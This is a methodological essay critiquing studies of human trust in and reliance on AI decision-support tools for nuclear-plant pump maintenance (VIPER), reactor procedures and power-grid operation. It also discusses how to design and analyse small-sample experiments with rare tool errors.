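Transparency produced a small but real gain in confidence ratings, 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but it did not bring people's own estimates closer to the model's. Researchers who measured only confidence would have reported that transparency builds trust.

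In a further experiment, participants gave an estimate before they saw the model. Those who could see its formula corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A study that asks for an estimate first may therefore miss a problem that would appear in everyday use.

A difference between ratings and behaviour may also come from a small sample. In *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 20 students decided whether to accept an AI's advice on medication doses. They gave higher trust ratings to counterfactual explanations than to plain-language ones (5.60 and 5.03) and accepted more of the advice that came with them (84% and 73%), but the overall effect of explanation format on acceptance just missed significance (*p* = 0.060). The paper concludes that format had no effect on acceptance. A safer reading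 is that acceptance moved in the same direction as the trust ratings, but the study was too small to be sure that format affected acceptance.

These problems also affect reviews of such experiments. Raees and Papangelis list example-based and feature-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, although the experiments they reviewed measured appropriate reliance in different ways.

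Different measures don't explain all the conflicting results. Bansal and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues both looked at what people did when the AI was wrong, but they got opposite results. Their baselines differed, since only the review and law tasks showed the AI's confidence, but the difference in explanations probably matters more. A highlighted phrase in a beer review supports the AI's answer whether or not that answer is right, while a maze path that goes through a wall shows that the AI made an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering it.

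On the current evidence, the best explanation for why explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance is that they help people verify the AI's recommendations. When people can't easily check an explanation, it may persuade them to accept a recommendation even if it is wrong. The price experiment by Matschak and colleagues suggests that both effects can occur at once. No experiment described here both varied how easy an explanation was to check and included a placebo of equal length. Researchers could do this with the pump tool by showing some technicians the line about vibration with a graph of the last six months, others the line alone, and others the sentence about maintenance records. They could then compare how often each group accepts the tool's wrong recommendations and its correct ones.

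## Trust studies of a nuclear maintenance interface

The technician's pump tool resembles VIPER, Idaho National Laboratory's program for diagnosing pump faults. The laboratory developed it with PSEG, owner of the Salem nuclear plant, where waterbox fouling is common and reduces power output. Between 2022 and 2024, the laboratory reported four studies of how people respond to VIPER's interface. None of them can establish whether the explanations it gives change trust, for reasons that differ between studies.

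### What the user sees

The main screen, as Walker and colleagues described it in 2023, surrounds the diagnosis with information that an engineer can use to question it:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Healthy", waterbox fouling or another fault | Whether to do the maintenance now or wait |
| Model confidence | How sure the model is of the diagnosis | Whether the model has learned from similar readings |
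| Novelty warning | Whether the readings resemble the training data | Whether the diagnosis is wrong |
| Feature importance | Which readings drove the diagnosis, according to LIME or SHAP | Whether those readings reveal the pump's condition |
| History | A reading's recent trend, a 24-hour forecast and its usual range | What caused any change |

The novelty warning is there because most of the models in the laboratory's tests were overconfident about readings unlike their training data.

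It is unclear how well the warning works. Walker and colleagues report that their detector was 94% accurate on 972 test records, but they had chosen only records outside the range of the training data. The test therefore could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In 2024, Walker and colleagues ran VIPER on four test cases, and it classed all four as unlike the training data, including two that they considered easy to diagnose. If the warning is always on, engineers will soon learn to ignore it. Walker and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted or that, with so many variables, almost any pump looks unusual.

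The 2024 version also has three models that vote on the diagnosis. Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER*, the product page through which it licenses the software, advertises this as making diagnoses more robust. In four test cases, one of the models, a neural network, was right every time. The majority was right in three, but in the fourth the other two models missed a fouled waterbox and outvoted the neural network. Four cases are too few to show whether voting is better than using the neural network alone, but the choice matters for trust studies because it determines which errors users see.

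### Two analysts and six scenarios

Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) report the first experiment in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*. They define trust as "reliance upon a person, object, process, or system". This definition merges trust as an attitude with reliance as a behaviour, so an analyst who acts on the model's output counts as trusting it, whatever her reasons.

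Two analysts from the plant's monitoring centre took part. Their job is to spot problems in plant systems and recommend maintenance. Each went through six scenarios in random order, in which the model diagnosed a pump as healthy or fouled with low (50–70%), medium (71–90%) or high (over 90%) confidence. The analysts thought aloud, and the study measured their trust by whether they then recommended clearing the waterbox or delayed to get more information.

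The researchers kept the screen sparse so that the analysts would depend on the model and not on their own diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to rule out coincidental agreement, but it also left the analysts with no way to check the model. A careful analyst who can't check a diagnosis will probably choose to delay for more information.

That is what happened in 11 of the 12 decisions:

| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | Analyst A | Analyst B | What the researchers expected |
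|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Low | Delay | Delay | No expectation |
| Healthy | Medium | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Healthy | High | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Fouled | Low | Delay | Delay | No expectation |
| Fouled | Medium | Delay | Delay | Act |
| Fouled | High | Delay | Act | Act |

Analyst A would have given the same answers without the interface. In the four scenarios with an expected answer, A departed from it twice and B once, although the figures in the report's text are three and two. Someone who always chose to delay would have matched two of the four expected answers.

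The healthy scenarios do not measure trust, because an analyst will delay cleaning whether they believe the model or ignore it. The fouled scenarios are a little more informative, but an analyst may believe a waterbox is fouled and still think cleaning can wait. Both analysts had said in earlier interviews that lost power, and so lost revenue, was important when they considered maintenance.

Agarwal and colleagues first claim that the choice between acting and delaying measured trust with strong construct validity. After seeing the results, they concede that their measures failed. The model never recommended an action that the analysts could accept or reject, and nobody told the analysts whether their decisions were correct. With only two participants and a failed measure, the test can't support the researchers' conclusion that it "showed conclusively" that the analysts did not trust the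 model unless it matched their own view.

The analysts' comments are more useful than their decisions. Both were surprised that the model used the motor's bearing temperatures, which they did not consider useful on their own for diagnosing fouling. When such readings ranked high in the feature-importance chart, the analysts became more sceptical. The explanation therefore seems to have lowered their trust, as a good explanation should if it exposes bad reasoning.

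The reasoning may not have been bad. SHAP ranked the outboard bearing temperature second in importance overall, and the best-performing model in one of the laboratory's comparisons used it. The analysts recommended removing the bearing temperatures from the main display. If the model kept using them, hiding them would probably make the explanation more convincing but less faithful.

Both analysts also wanted to see how readings had changed over time. One would have trusted the model more with a history of motor current on the same screen. The researchers thought the analysts were confusing trust with the ability to verify the model quickly, and took their requests for more data as a sign of distrust. But the trends were missing only because the outputs used for the scenarios did not include them, so the experiment cannot separate distrust of the model from dissatisfaction with an incomplete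 screen.

### What 32 conference delegates agreed with

In 2023, the laboratory took a simplified version of the interface to a conference on nuclear instrumentation. The researchers demonstrated and explained it, and 32 people answered a short survey. Eleven described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, and only two had no experience of it. Walker and colleagues report these answers:

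| Statement, in paraphrase | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display gave enough information to trust the recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The explanation figure helped me feel comfortable with the recommendation | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| I would trust the model over my own contrary conclusion | 7 | 16 | 9 |

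They conclude that the survey supports the hypothesis that "the app’s explainability fosters user trust in the algorithm". To support this causal claim, they needed a second group that saw the same recommendation without the explanation figure. Everybody saw the figure, so there is no way to tell how many of the 27 would have agreed without it. To answer the second question, people had to judge the figure's effect on themselves, which they may not be able to do. That question is also about comfort, although the write-up treats agreement as increased trust.

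The first question has a similar problem, because it concerns the information on the screen. A delegate can agree that there is enough information to trust a recommendation and still doubt it.

The delegates had nothing at stake and made no maintenance decisions, so nobody knows whether the explanation would have helped them catch a wrong diagnosis. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and probably included none of the plant's monitoring staff, for whom they had designed the tool. They had removed many plant-specific features from the conference version because the delegates would not have known the plant. Specialists might have questioned the remaining features, as the two analysts did in 2022 when they asked why the model gave weight to bearing temperatures.

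People can also agree with positive statements out of politeness, particularly if the developers are standing nearby. Politeness could easily have raised the first two scores, which concerned the quality of the developers' work. It can't be the whole explanation, since nine delegates disagreed with each of the last two statements.

The survey's summary also goes beyond the answers when it suggests that people who get enough information to trust a recommendation would probably be comfortable acting on it without understanding the algorithm. This rests on a correlation of 0.60 between the first and third answers, which means only that people who agreed more strongly with one statement tended to agree more strongly with the other. Since 27 people agreed with the first statement and only 11 with the third, at least 16 thought there was enough information but did not say they would be comfortable.

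The last question comes closest to measuring reliance, because it is about a disagreement between the person and the model. Only seven people said they would side with the model, but this doesn't show that the other 25 distrusted it. The right answer depends on who is more likely to be correct when the two disagree. The question didn't specify this, so "neutral" was a sensible response. One delegate gave a better answer than the form allowed, which was to investigate the first such disagreement and, if the model turned out to be right, accept its output more readily in future.

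### Trust but verify

The analysts' requests for more data changed how the laboratory viewed trust. Nuclear workers learn not to depend on a single source of information. In a control room, for instance, one person gives an instruction, another repeats it, and the first confirms it before anyone acts. Walker and colleagues argue that a tool will fail if workers must abandon this habit to use it, and they propose designing for "trust but verify" instead.

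They define this as a way of making decisions that includes both adhering to the model's recommendation, which counts as trust, and evaluating other sources of information, which counts as verification. Applied to the technician, the definition works out as follows:

| What she does | Trust | Verification | What the labels miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation without checking | Yes | No | She may be in a hurry or obeying a rule |
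| Checks, finds support and follows it | Yes | Yes | The other evidence may have been enough by itself |
| Checks, finds an error and rejects it | No | Yes | She may still trust the tool about most pumps |
| Rejects it without checking | No | No | She may already know that a sensor is broken |

The definition describes nuclear work realistically and doesn't treat every check as a sign of distrust. But when the tool is wrong, her best response is to check the recommendation and reject it, which counts as a lack of trust. A study designed to increase both trust and verification would therefore reward her for checking a wrong recommendation and following it anyway.

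The current readings, their history and the feature rankings that VIPER shows next to a diagnosis are not sources of information independent of the model, although the laboratory presents them as ways of verifying the diagnosis. If a faulty sensor reports a high differential temperature, the model may diagnose fouling, LIME may rank that temperature first, and the history plot will show that it is unusually high, all because of the same faulty sensor.

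An independent check of the diagnosis would use data that the model doesn't. The pressure at the pump's inlet would be suitable. Walker and colleagues (2024) mention that fouling usually raises it and that plant staff measure it by hand. A study could record whether analysts ask for this measurement and whether they ask more often when the diagnosis is wrong.

Verification also takes time, and the models were meant to save labour. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if operators can't trust a model, they will spend at least as long on each decision as before, because the model becomes one more thing to check. "Trust but verify" avoids this only if the interface makes checking faster or helps people decide which diagnoses to check. Neither depends on trust alone, so researchers would have to measure how long the checks take and how accurate they are.

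### Confidence as the main outcome

Walker and colleagues then propose an experiment to test whether the model improves decisions. Participants would choose whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without it. The order of the two conditions would vary between participants, so that practice would not favour either.

This clearly improves on the 2022 experiment. The model would recommend an action, so researchers could see whether people accepted it. They would also record whether each decision was correct and how long it took. However, the main outcome would be participants' confidence in their decisions, rated from 1 to 10. If confidence was higher with the recommendation, the researchers would conclude that the model had improved people's ability to make decisions.

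Greater confidence doesn't imply greater accuracy. An analyst who thinks a waterbox is fouled will feel surer when the model gives the same diagnosis, even if it is wrong. In the question-answering study described earlier, participants grew more confident after reading the AI's explanations but were no more accurate.

The proposal would also combine confidence, speed and accuracy into an overall score, which could hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose an analyst judges six scenarios in each condition, with ten minutes allowed for each one:

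| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6 out of 10 (0.60) | 9 out of 10 (0.90) |
| Average time left | 5 of 10 minutes (0.50) | 8 of 10 minutes (0.80) |
| Correct decisions | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
| Average of the three | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The score rises because the analyst works faster and with more confidence, despite making more mistakes. The proposal doesn't specify how to weight the three measures. Giving accuracy more weight would reduce the problem, and reporting the measures separately would remove it.

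Confidence is still worth recording because an analyst who is right but unsure may call in a colleague or put off necessary work, so a justified gain in confidence could save time. Researchers can check whether a gain is justified by comparing confidence in correct decisions with confidence in wrong ones. A recommendation that raises the first from 6 to 9 and lowers the second from 6 to 4 has helped people recognise their mistakes, whereas one that raises both to 9 has made their mistakes harder to catch.

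The proposal does not mention wrong recommendations either. If every recommendation were right, a participant who accepted them all without checking would be fast, accurate and probably confident. Her results would support all three of the study's hypotheses, even though she did the opposite of "trust but verify".

The two screens would differ only in whether they included the recommendation, so even a successful result would not show the effect of explanations. The comparison might not isolate the effect of the recommendation either. If the feature-importance chart stayed on both screens, a participant could read the model's diagnosis from it in the condition meant to hide it.

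### Five minutes at an exhibition

The laboratory had not reported running this experiment by 2024, when Walker and colleagues published two other studies. The first took place at an innovation fair for PSEG employees. Researchers demonstrated VIPER on a laptop for two to five minutes and asked up to four questions. Between 14 and 24 people answered each question, and at least three control-room operators looked at the interface.

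Most respondents liked the screen. In 17 of 22 comments on whether it contained anything unnecessary, respondents said it did not. When the researchers asked what was missing, five people said nothing was, three wanted to see how the current readings compared with normal ones, and two wanted an estimate of the time to failure. A technician deciding whether to do maintenance now or at the next shutdown would need that estimate, since the diagnosis doesn't show how long the pump will last.

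No question measured trust. In the closest one, participants chose which of two future experiments was more important. Seven chose a study of trust, and five chose the study of decisions with and without the diagnosis. This is very weak evidence for Walker and colleagues' conclusion that the participants saw trust in AI as a key research priority, because there were only two options and the split was seven to five.

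The trust study itself is a better idea than the vote for it. It would compare three screens:

1. the diagnosis alone
2. the diagnosis with the pump's signals
3. the diagnosis with the signals and the explanations.

Comparing the second and third screens would isolate the effect of the explanations, which none of the laboratory's earlier studies could do. The hypothesis, however, is that trust will rise as the screen provides more information. The study would also have to include wrong diagnoses to show whether the extra trust was deserved.

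Three people at the fair also made remarks about AI coming to replace them. An employee with this worry might be wary of the tool even if she believes every diagnosis it makes. She could score low on a trust questionnaire for reasons that no explanation of a pump would change. Walker and colleagues recognise this and recommend studying perceived threats to job security alongside trust.

### Workload and situation awareness

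In the second 2024 study, seven people with some experience of maintenance work or maintenance software took part in remote sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. They commented on the interface for ten minutes before anyone explained it, then went through a fouling scenario with a researcher and answered questions about the design. A researcher operated the interface throughout.

They also filled in three questionnaires. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate the workload of a task. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), designed for pilots, they rate how well they could follow a situation and how much attention it took. The third is a single question about ease of use.

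| Rating | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 1 to 20, higher is more demanding | 7.00 |
| Effort (NASA-TLX) | 1 to 20, higher is more effort | 5.29 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 1 to 20, higher is more frustrating | 6.29 |
| Ease of use | 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult) | 2.71 |
| Information (SART) | 1 to 20, higher is more | 16.00 |
| Attention (SART) | 1 to 20, higher is more | 12.71 |
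| Mental workload (SART) | 1 to 20, higher is more | 11.14 |

Walker and colleagues read these as signs that the interface is fairly easy to use and gives people the information they need. The participants did find it fairly easy, but they were directing someone else's use of the mouse and had no maintenance decision to get right. Without ratings of the plant's existing software for comparison, it is unknown whether VIPER would reduce an analyst's workload or add to it. The two ratings of mental load differ by about four points, possibly because the questionnaires word the item differently.

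Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, such as whether the pump is failing. SART measures how well informed people feel, and they can feel well informed while being wrong. In the interview, researchers tested awareness more directly by asking each participant for the model's current diagnosis, the most important item on the screen. Six of the seven answered correctly. The seventh did not, even though the group gave the available information an average rating of 16 out of 20.

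The study was good at finding design problems. For instance, a set of check boxes confused most participants, and two thought the overall diagnosis did not stand out from the individual models' diagnoses. Seven people are often enough to find such problems. But neither 2024 study measured trust, so they can't support the claim in the report's summary that interacting with VIPER "builds trust".

### Counting matches over time

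The 2024 report discusses how the laboratory could measure trust in future. It treats trust as an attitude that questionnaires measure and reliance as the corresponding behaviour, and it notes that trust and distrust may coexist. This is a large advance on the 2022 definition. The report also says the Jian scale has high construct validity, which looks doubtful after the factor analyses by Scharowski and colleagues.

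Walker and colleagues also outline an experiment on how trust changes over time, which resembles a suggestion from someone at the fair. Users would enter their own diagnosis before VIPER revealed the model's. The researchers expect trust to grow as the two diagnoses match more often.

The protocol is sequential, which is an advantage, but matching the tool's answer is not a measure of trust. If every pump is obviously healthy, an analyst who dislikes the tool will still give the same answer as it does every time.

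The operator and the tool can also match on a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example of 100 pumps, each operator's first answer agreed with the tool's on 70, and on 10 of those both were wrong, so one match in seven would build trust on a shared mistake. On the other 30 pumps, the tool was right 20 times. If mismatches lower trust, operators will lose trust in the tool mostly when it could have corrected them.

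The design needs three additions to avoid this. Users should be able to revise their diagnosis after seeing the model's, so researchers can measure reliance. They should later learn what an inspection of the waterbox found, so they can tell a useful disagreement from a bad one. They should also rate their trust at intervals, because the researchers expect matches to increase trust, and testing that hypothesis requires a separate measure of trust.

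### Access to the plant, and what came later

Many of these weaknesses arose because nuclear workers are hard to reach. Walker and colleagues explain that these workers spend most of their time in highly secure areas. The innovation fair gave the researchers a rare chance to meet them because PSEG held it in a training centre outside the security fence. Few visitors had time for a long session, and some answered only the first two questions. The researchers had planned a paper questionnaire but switched to spoken questions because more people responded. They list the short visits, the limited choice of answers and the lack of hands-on use as limitations.

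These constraints explain the small samples, the use of conference delegates and the remote sessions, but not the lack of a comparison group in 2023. With little extra work, the researchers could have shown half of the delegates a version without the explanation figure.

Later work turned to language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers to identify what might affect trust in a VIPER chatbot. Of these, 21 discussed trustworthiness, nine the system's performance, six perceived risk and five the operator's skill. Yamani and colleagues follow Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude, so the laboratory's researchers no longer all equate trust with reliance.

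Yamani and colleagues also describe experiments in progress, one of which tests whether colour-coding a chatbot's answers by confidence affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending it to compare university students with laboratory employees. This could help show how far results from students apply to people with technical jobs, although laboratory employees are not plant analysts either.

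The programme of the American Nuclear Society's conference *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology (NPIC&HMIT 2025)* lists three more papers by the laboratory's researchers. One is a human-factors evaluation of the maintenance interface, by the same seven people who wrote the 2024 report. Another takes a systems approach to the safe and reliable use of AI in nuclear electricity generation. The third applies heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers judge a design against a list of usability principles, to a maintenance chatbot. This method can find design faults but doesn't measure users' trust. A journal article, *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, reviews research on explainability and trust and identifies gaps in it.

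As of October 2026, the laboratory does not appear to have published results from the colour-coding experiment, the 12-scenario study or the comparison of three screens. It already offers VIPER under licence for diagnosing pumps at nuclear plants, so a plant could start using the interface before anyone has tested whether its explanations help analysts notice a wrong diagnosis.

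## Experiments with few operators and rare tool errors

Suppose a nuclear plant lends researchers seven operators for an afternoon to test whether VIPER's explanations help people notice a wrong diagnosis. Even with a proper comparison group and a good measure of reliance, the test could be inconclusive, because a good tool makes few of the wrong diagnoses the researchers want to study.

### Too few wrong recommendations

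If a tool is 95% accurate and an operator sees 12 cases, the chance that all 12 recommendations are correct is 0.95 to the power 12, or 54%. About half the operators would never see the tool make a mistake. The seven operators would see 84 recommendations in total, and about four would be wrong (84 × 0.05 = 4.2).

If the operator accepts two of the four wrong recommendations, the over-reliance rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 93%. If the operator rejects all four, the true rate could still be as high as 60%. RSR is even harder to estimate because it counts only the wrong recommendations on cases that the operator first got right, which leaves two cases if the operator got half of the four right.

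To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 96 wrong recommendations. At an error rate of 5%, they would need 1,920 cases to get that many, or about 274 for each operator. This estimate is optimistic because it treats one person's 274 decisions as if 274 people had made them.

Researchers can choose the cases so that every operator sees exactly one wrong recommendation, rather than leaving the errors to chance. This at least provides data from the half of the sample that would otherwise contribute none, but it still yields only seven observations, one from each operator.

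### Raising the error rate

The easiest way to observe more responses to wrong recommendations is to raise the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong in 3 cases out of 12, the seven operators see 21 wrong recommendations in total instead of four. Many laboratory experiments do something similar. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

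But people should treat a tool that is right 75% of the time differently from one that is right 95% of the time. Suppose an operator working alone is right in 85% of cases, there are two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's:

| | Tool right 95% of the time | Tool right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, operator wrong | 14.25% of cases | 11.25% of cases |
| Operator right, tool wrong | 4.25% of cases | 21.25% of cases |
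| Tool right when they disagree | 77% | 35% |

If nothing on the screen helps an operator tell whether she or the tool is right, she should follow the first tool whenever they disagree and ignore the second. An experiment with the second tool would show how operators treat a tool that they should ignore and that the plant would never buy.

Operators will also notice the errors. Yamani and colleagues describe a model by Hoff and Bashir that separates dispositional trust (a person's general tendency to trust automation), situational trust (dependent on the circumstances) and learned trust (based on experience with the system). A high error rate lowers learned trust while the researchers are trying to measure it. If they tell operators that the tool is 95% accurate, operators who find out after each case whether the tool was right will soon stop believing this.

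The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, faced this problem in its simulator programme. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (September 2025), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note that much of the research on trust in automation concerns systems of moderate or low reliability, which nuclear plants are unlikely to use. In one experiment, they therefore made the automation about 90% reliable and told the 45 participants, all university students, that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

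The students worked through an emergency procedure with 25 steps, and the automation got two of them wrong. Both errors were in the 17 steps where a student checked the state of an instrument or control. The researchers planted no errors in the other two types of task, monitoring a reading for changes and operating a control, because each had only four steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would catch the automation operating the wrong control, which could do more harm than misreading a gauge.

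Each student did the procedure twice, with different levels of automation, so the full sample would have faced 180 wrong outcomes, far more than seven operators could. But the experiment measured performance by reaction time, which doesn't distinguish quickly accepting a wrong outcome from quickly rejecting it.

### More cases or one late failure

The researchers could keep the error rate at 5% and show each operator more cases. To see 20 wrong recommendations, an operator would have to judge 400 cases, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

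Even then, 20 decisions by one operator are worth less than one decision each by 20 operators, because some people are more inclined to accept advice than others. A standard formula gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative about operators in general:

effective number = *k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of operators, *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each one sees, and *r* is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With seven operators and a correlation of 0.3, three wrong recommendations each give as much information as 13 independent decisions, and 20 each give as much as 21. The equivalent number of independent decisions cannot exceed 7 / 0.3, or about 23, however long the experiment lasts. More cases still help researchers learn how these seven people behave, but beyond a certain point the researchers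 need more people.

Inserting a single tool error late in the session takes much less time. An operator sees, say, 39 correct recommendations and then a wrong one. By then she has had a chance to develop the trust she would have in a good tool, so she responds much more as she would at the plant.

This method works only once per operator, so if five of the seven accept the wrong recommendation, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from 29% to 96%. The result also depends heavily on which failure the researchers choose, since an obvious error would make any interface look safe. They could give different operators different failures, but with seven people they could not separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the person.

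Comparing two interfaces is harder still. Suppose 8 of 10 operators accept the planted error when the interface shows no explanation, and 4 of 10 accept it when the interface shows one. The explanation seems to halve over-reliance, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* = 0.17. The researchers would need about 23 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

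### Testing each operator on both screens

A within-person design needs fewer people because each operator uses both interfaces, so differences between operators largely cancel out. If operators' trust ratings of two screens correlate at 0.6, eight operators who rate both screens would give as precise a comparison as 40 who rate one each.

The drawback of having each operator use both screens is that what she learns on the first affects how she uses the second. An operator who saw the tool fail on the first screen will be on guard when she uses the second, so this design works poorly with a planted failure. Varying the order of the screens spreads the problem across both but doesn't remove it.

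A pilot study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, illustrates how much a participant can carry over. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a test of ACAT, a neural-network tool that recommends actions to power-grid operators doing contingency analysis. In this analysis, operators work out which equipment would exceed its limits if they unexpectedly lost, say, one transmission line, and which actions they should take in response.

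*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience in real-time control-room operation. Over three part-days, he worked on seven scenarios in a replica control room, both with ACAT and with only the operating procedures and his own knowledge. He could test a solution in a study mode before applying it to the simulated grid.

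Grid problems often have several acceptable solutions, so the researchers couldn't simply mark his decisions right or wrong. Instead they recorded:

- how long he took
- an action penalty for how much he changed the grid
- a system penalty for how far equipment remained outside its limits
- heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises
- ratings of trust and workload after each trial
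- his comments during and after the work.

These measures are sensible for such a task because they separate how well he solved the problem from how much he liked the tool. The penalties also reflect the consequences of his decisions.

But in one easy scenario, he took 591 seconds on his first attempt and 194 seconds on his second, both without ACAT. On the third attempt, with ACAT, he took no measurable time because he had remembered the solution. His system penalty on the simulated grid fell from 112.69 to 8.41 on the second attempt and stayed there on the third, so ACAT did not cause the improvement.

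The result of another scenario is less clear. The operator's action penalty on the simulated grid was 369 without ACAT and 182 when he later had it. The study concludes that ACAT objectively helped him. It may have, but a repeat without ACAT also lowered the penalty, to 285, so practice could account for a good part of the gain.

In a third scenario, he was faster with ACAT although he had used it on his first attempt, so practice can't explain the difference. But he left the grid in a worse state, with a system penalty of 79 compared with 46 without ACAT. He had found a complete solution in study mode and then applied a shorter one that he was confident would work.

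The study also tested whether ACAT affected completion times and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.69). Because the only participant was one engineer, even a significant result could not have shown how ACAT affects operators in general, however many trials he completed.

### What one engineer's distrust can show

The engineer rated his trust in ACAT on a questionnaire adapted from Madsen and Gregor, which covers reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. After trials without ACAT, he rated his trust in the operating procedures instead. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.73 and 2.29 out of 5, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

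The procedures are a good baseline because operators would otherwise follow them. But in one version of the questionnaire the engineer judges whether ACAT analyses problems consistently, and in the other he judges whether the procedures help him analyse them consistently. The second is easier to agree with, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

His comments gave better reasons for the low ratings. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. It also recommended load shedding (deliberately cutting off customers) far more often than an operator would, and he solved every scenario without shedding load. Interpreting ACAT's advice took him longer than solving the problem himself, and in many scenarios he avoided using it.

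His distrust may therefore have been appropriate. The study can't confirm this because it did not evaluate each recommendation's quality separately. He also said he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. Still, one experienced engineer was enough to show the developers that they should use substation names and rethink how often the tool recommends load shedding. If they had responded to the low ratings by adding explanations, they would have been explaining recommendations that he had good reason to reject.

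*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) reports a study of an automotive press line with three experienced operators. They handled four simulated faults with a screen that showed only warnings and error codes, and the same four with a screen that added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. The study used the Jian scale and recorded response time and accuracy.

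Apak reports that trust was more balanced with the second screen, but gives no trust scores, response times or accuracy figures. Apak acknowledges in the limitations section that the differences were not statistically validated, yet concludes that explainable outputs support better calibration of trust. Apak also doesn't report the order of the two screens, which matters because operators who saw the same faults twice would have found the second round easier. The three operators made 24 decisions in all, so a small table could have listed every one.

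### Students in place of operators

Researchers who can't recruit enough operators usually use students instead, and the NRC has examined this substitution more carefully than most. Its researchers simplify the simulator and the procedure until a student's workload resembles an operator's, an approach they call "equal but different". For instance, they reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43%.

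Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall workload ratings, heart-rate variability, brain activity or blood oxygen in the brain. On a more detailed questionnaire, the experts reported lower demand on some mental processes, such as judging positions and quantities.

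With groups of this size, however, the 95% interval around a difference extends about half a standard deviation in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload. Lin and colleagues also had data from 30 experts on an older simulator with physical controls, 12 of whom reported high overall workload, compared with one of the 18 experts on the touchscreen. The older simulator came with a longer, more realistic procedure, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. But whether students resemble experts clearly depends on the experts and the task.

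Two groups can also give similar ratings that are both inaccurate. In a later reanalysis, the NRC found that students and operators both rated their workload lower than physiological measures indicated. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe the programme's experienced participants as formerly licensed operators and other nuclear specialists, who may not behave like a crew currently on shift.

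More importantly for trust experiments, the comparison covered workload, not trust or reliance. Lin and colleagues suggest that later research could extend the approach to automation. They also expect future operators to view technology differently from today's operators, which is a reason to doubt that students' trust resembles current operators' trust. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which task expertise and understanding of the AI both predicted trust. Students and operators differ greatly in task expertise and perhaps also in their understanding of the AI.

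The NRC experiment with 45 students measured trust with the Jian scale (abbreviated there as CTPA). Trust did not differ significantly between the two levels of automation, but the students' general attitudes to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and evaluated it. Those who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. Researchers can use the same questionnaires to check whether operators start with different attitudes from students. If they do, the students' results probably need adjusting, by an amount that is still unknown.

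Students are still useful for piloting the experiment. They can reveal that a planted error is too obvious or an instruction is confusing, which saves the operators' time for the final version. They may also be adequate for comparing two displays of the same reading. They are much less suitable for estimating how often operators will accept a wrong recommendation, because spotting the error may require knowledge of the plant.

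### Getting more from a small sample

Statistical models can make better use of scarce data, though they can't replace missing operators. A multilevel model separates the influences on each decision:

log-odds of accepting = average + operator + case + effect of the explanation

The operator term accounts for some people accepting more advice than others, and the case term for some errors being easier to spot. If an operator accepts the only wrong recommendation she sees, her raw over-reliance rate is 100%, but the model estimates a rate closer to the group's average, which helps researchers avoid reading too much into one decision. With seven operators, though, the model can only roughly estimate how much operators vary, so estimates for operators in general remain very uncertain.

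A Bayesian analysis can add information from outside the experiment. Researchers start with a prior, which describes what they believed beforehand, and update it with the new data. Suppose an earlier experiment found that students accepted 40% of wrong recommendations, and four operators now each see one wrong recommendation and three accept it:

| How much the student result counts | Estimated acceptance rate for operators |
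|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| As much as 4 operator decisions | (1.6 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 58% |
| As much as 20 operator decisions | (8 + 3) / (20 + 4) = 46% |

The last estimate mostly describes students. It is reasonable only if the researchers have reason to think students and operators respond alike, and the NRC comparison doesn't give them one. Publishing the estimate under several priors, as in this table, lets readers see how much it depends on the data from the four operators.

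### Claims about operator trust

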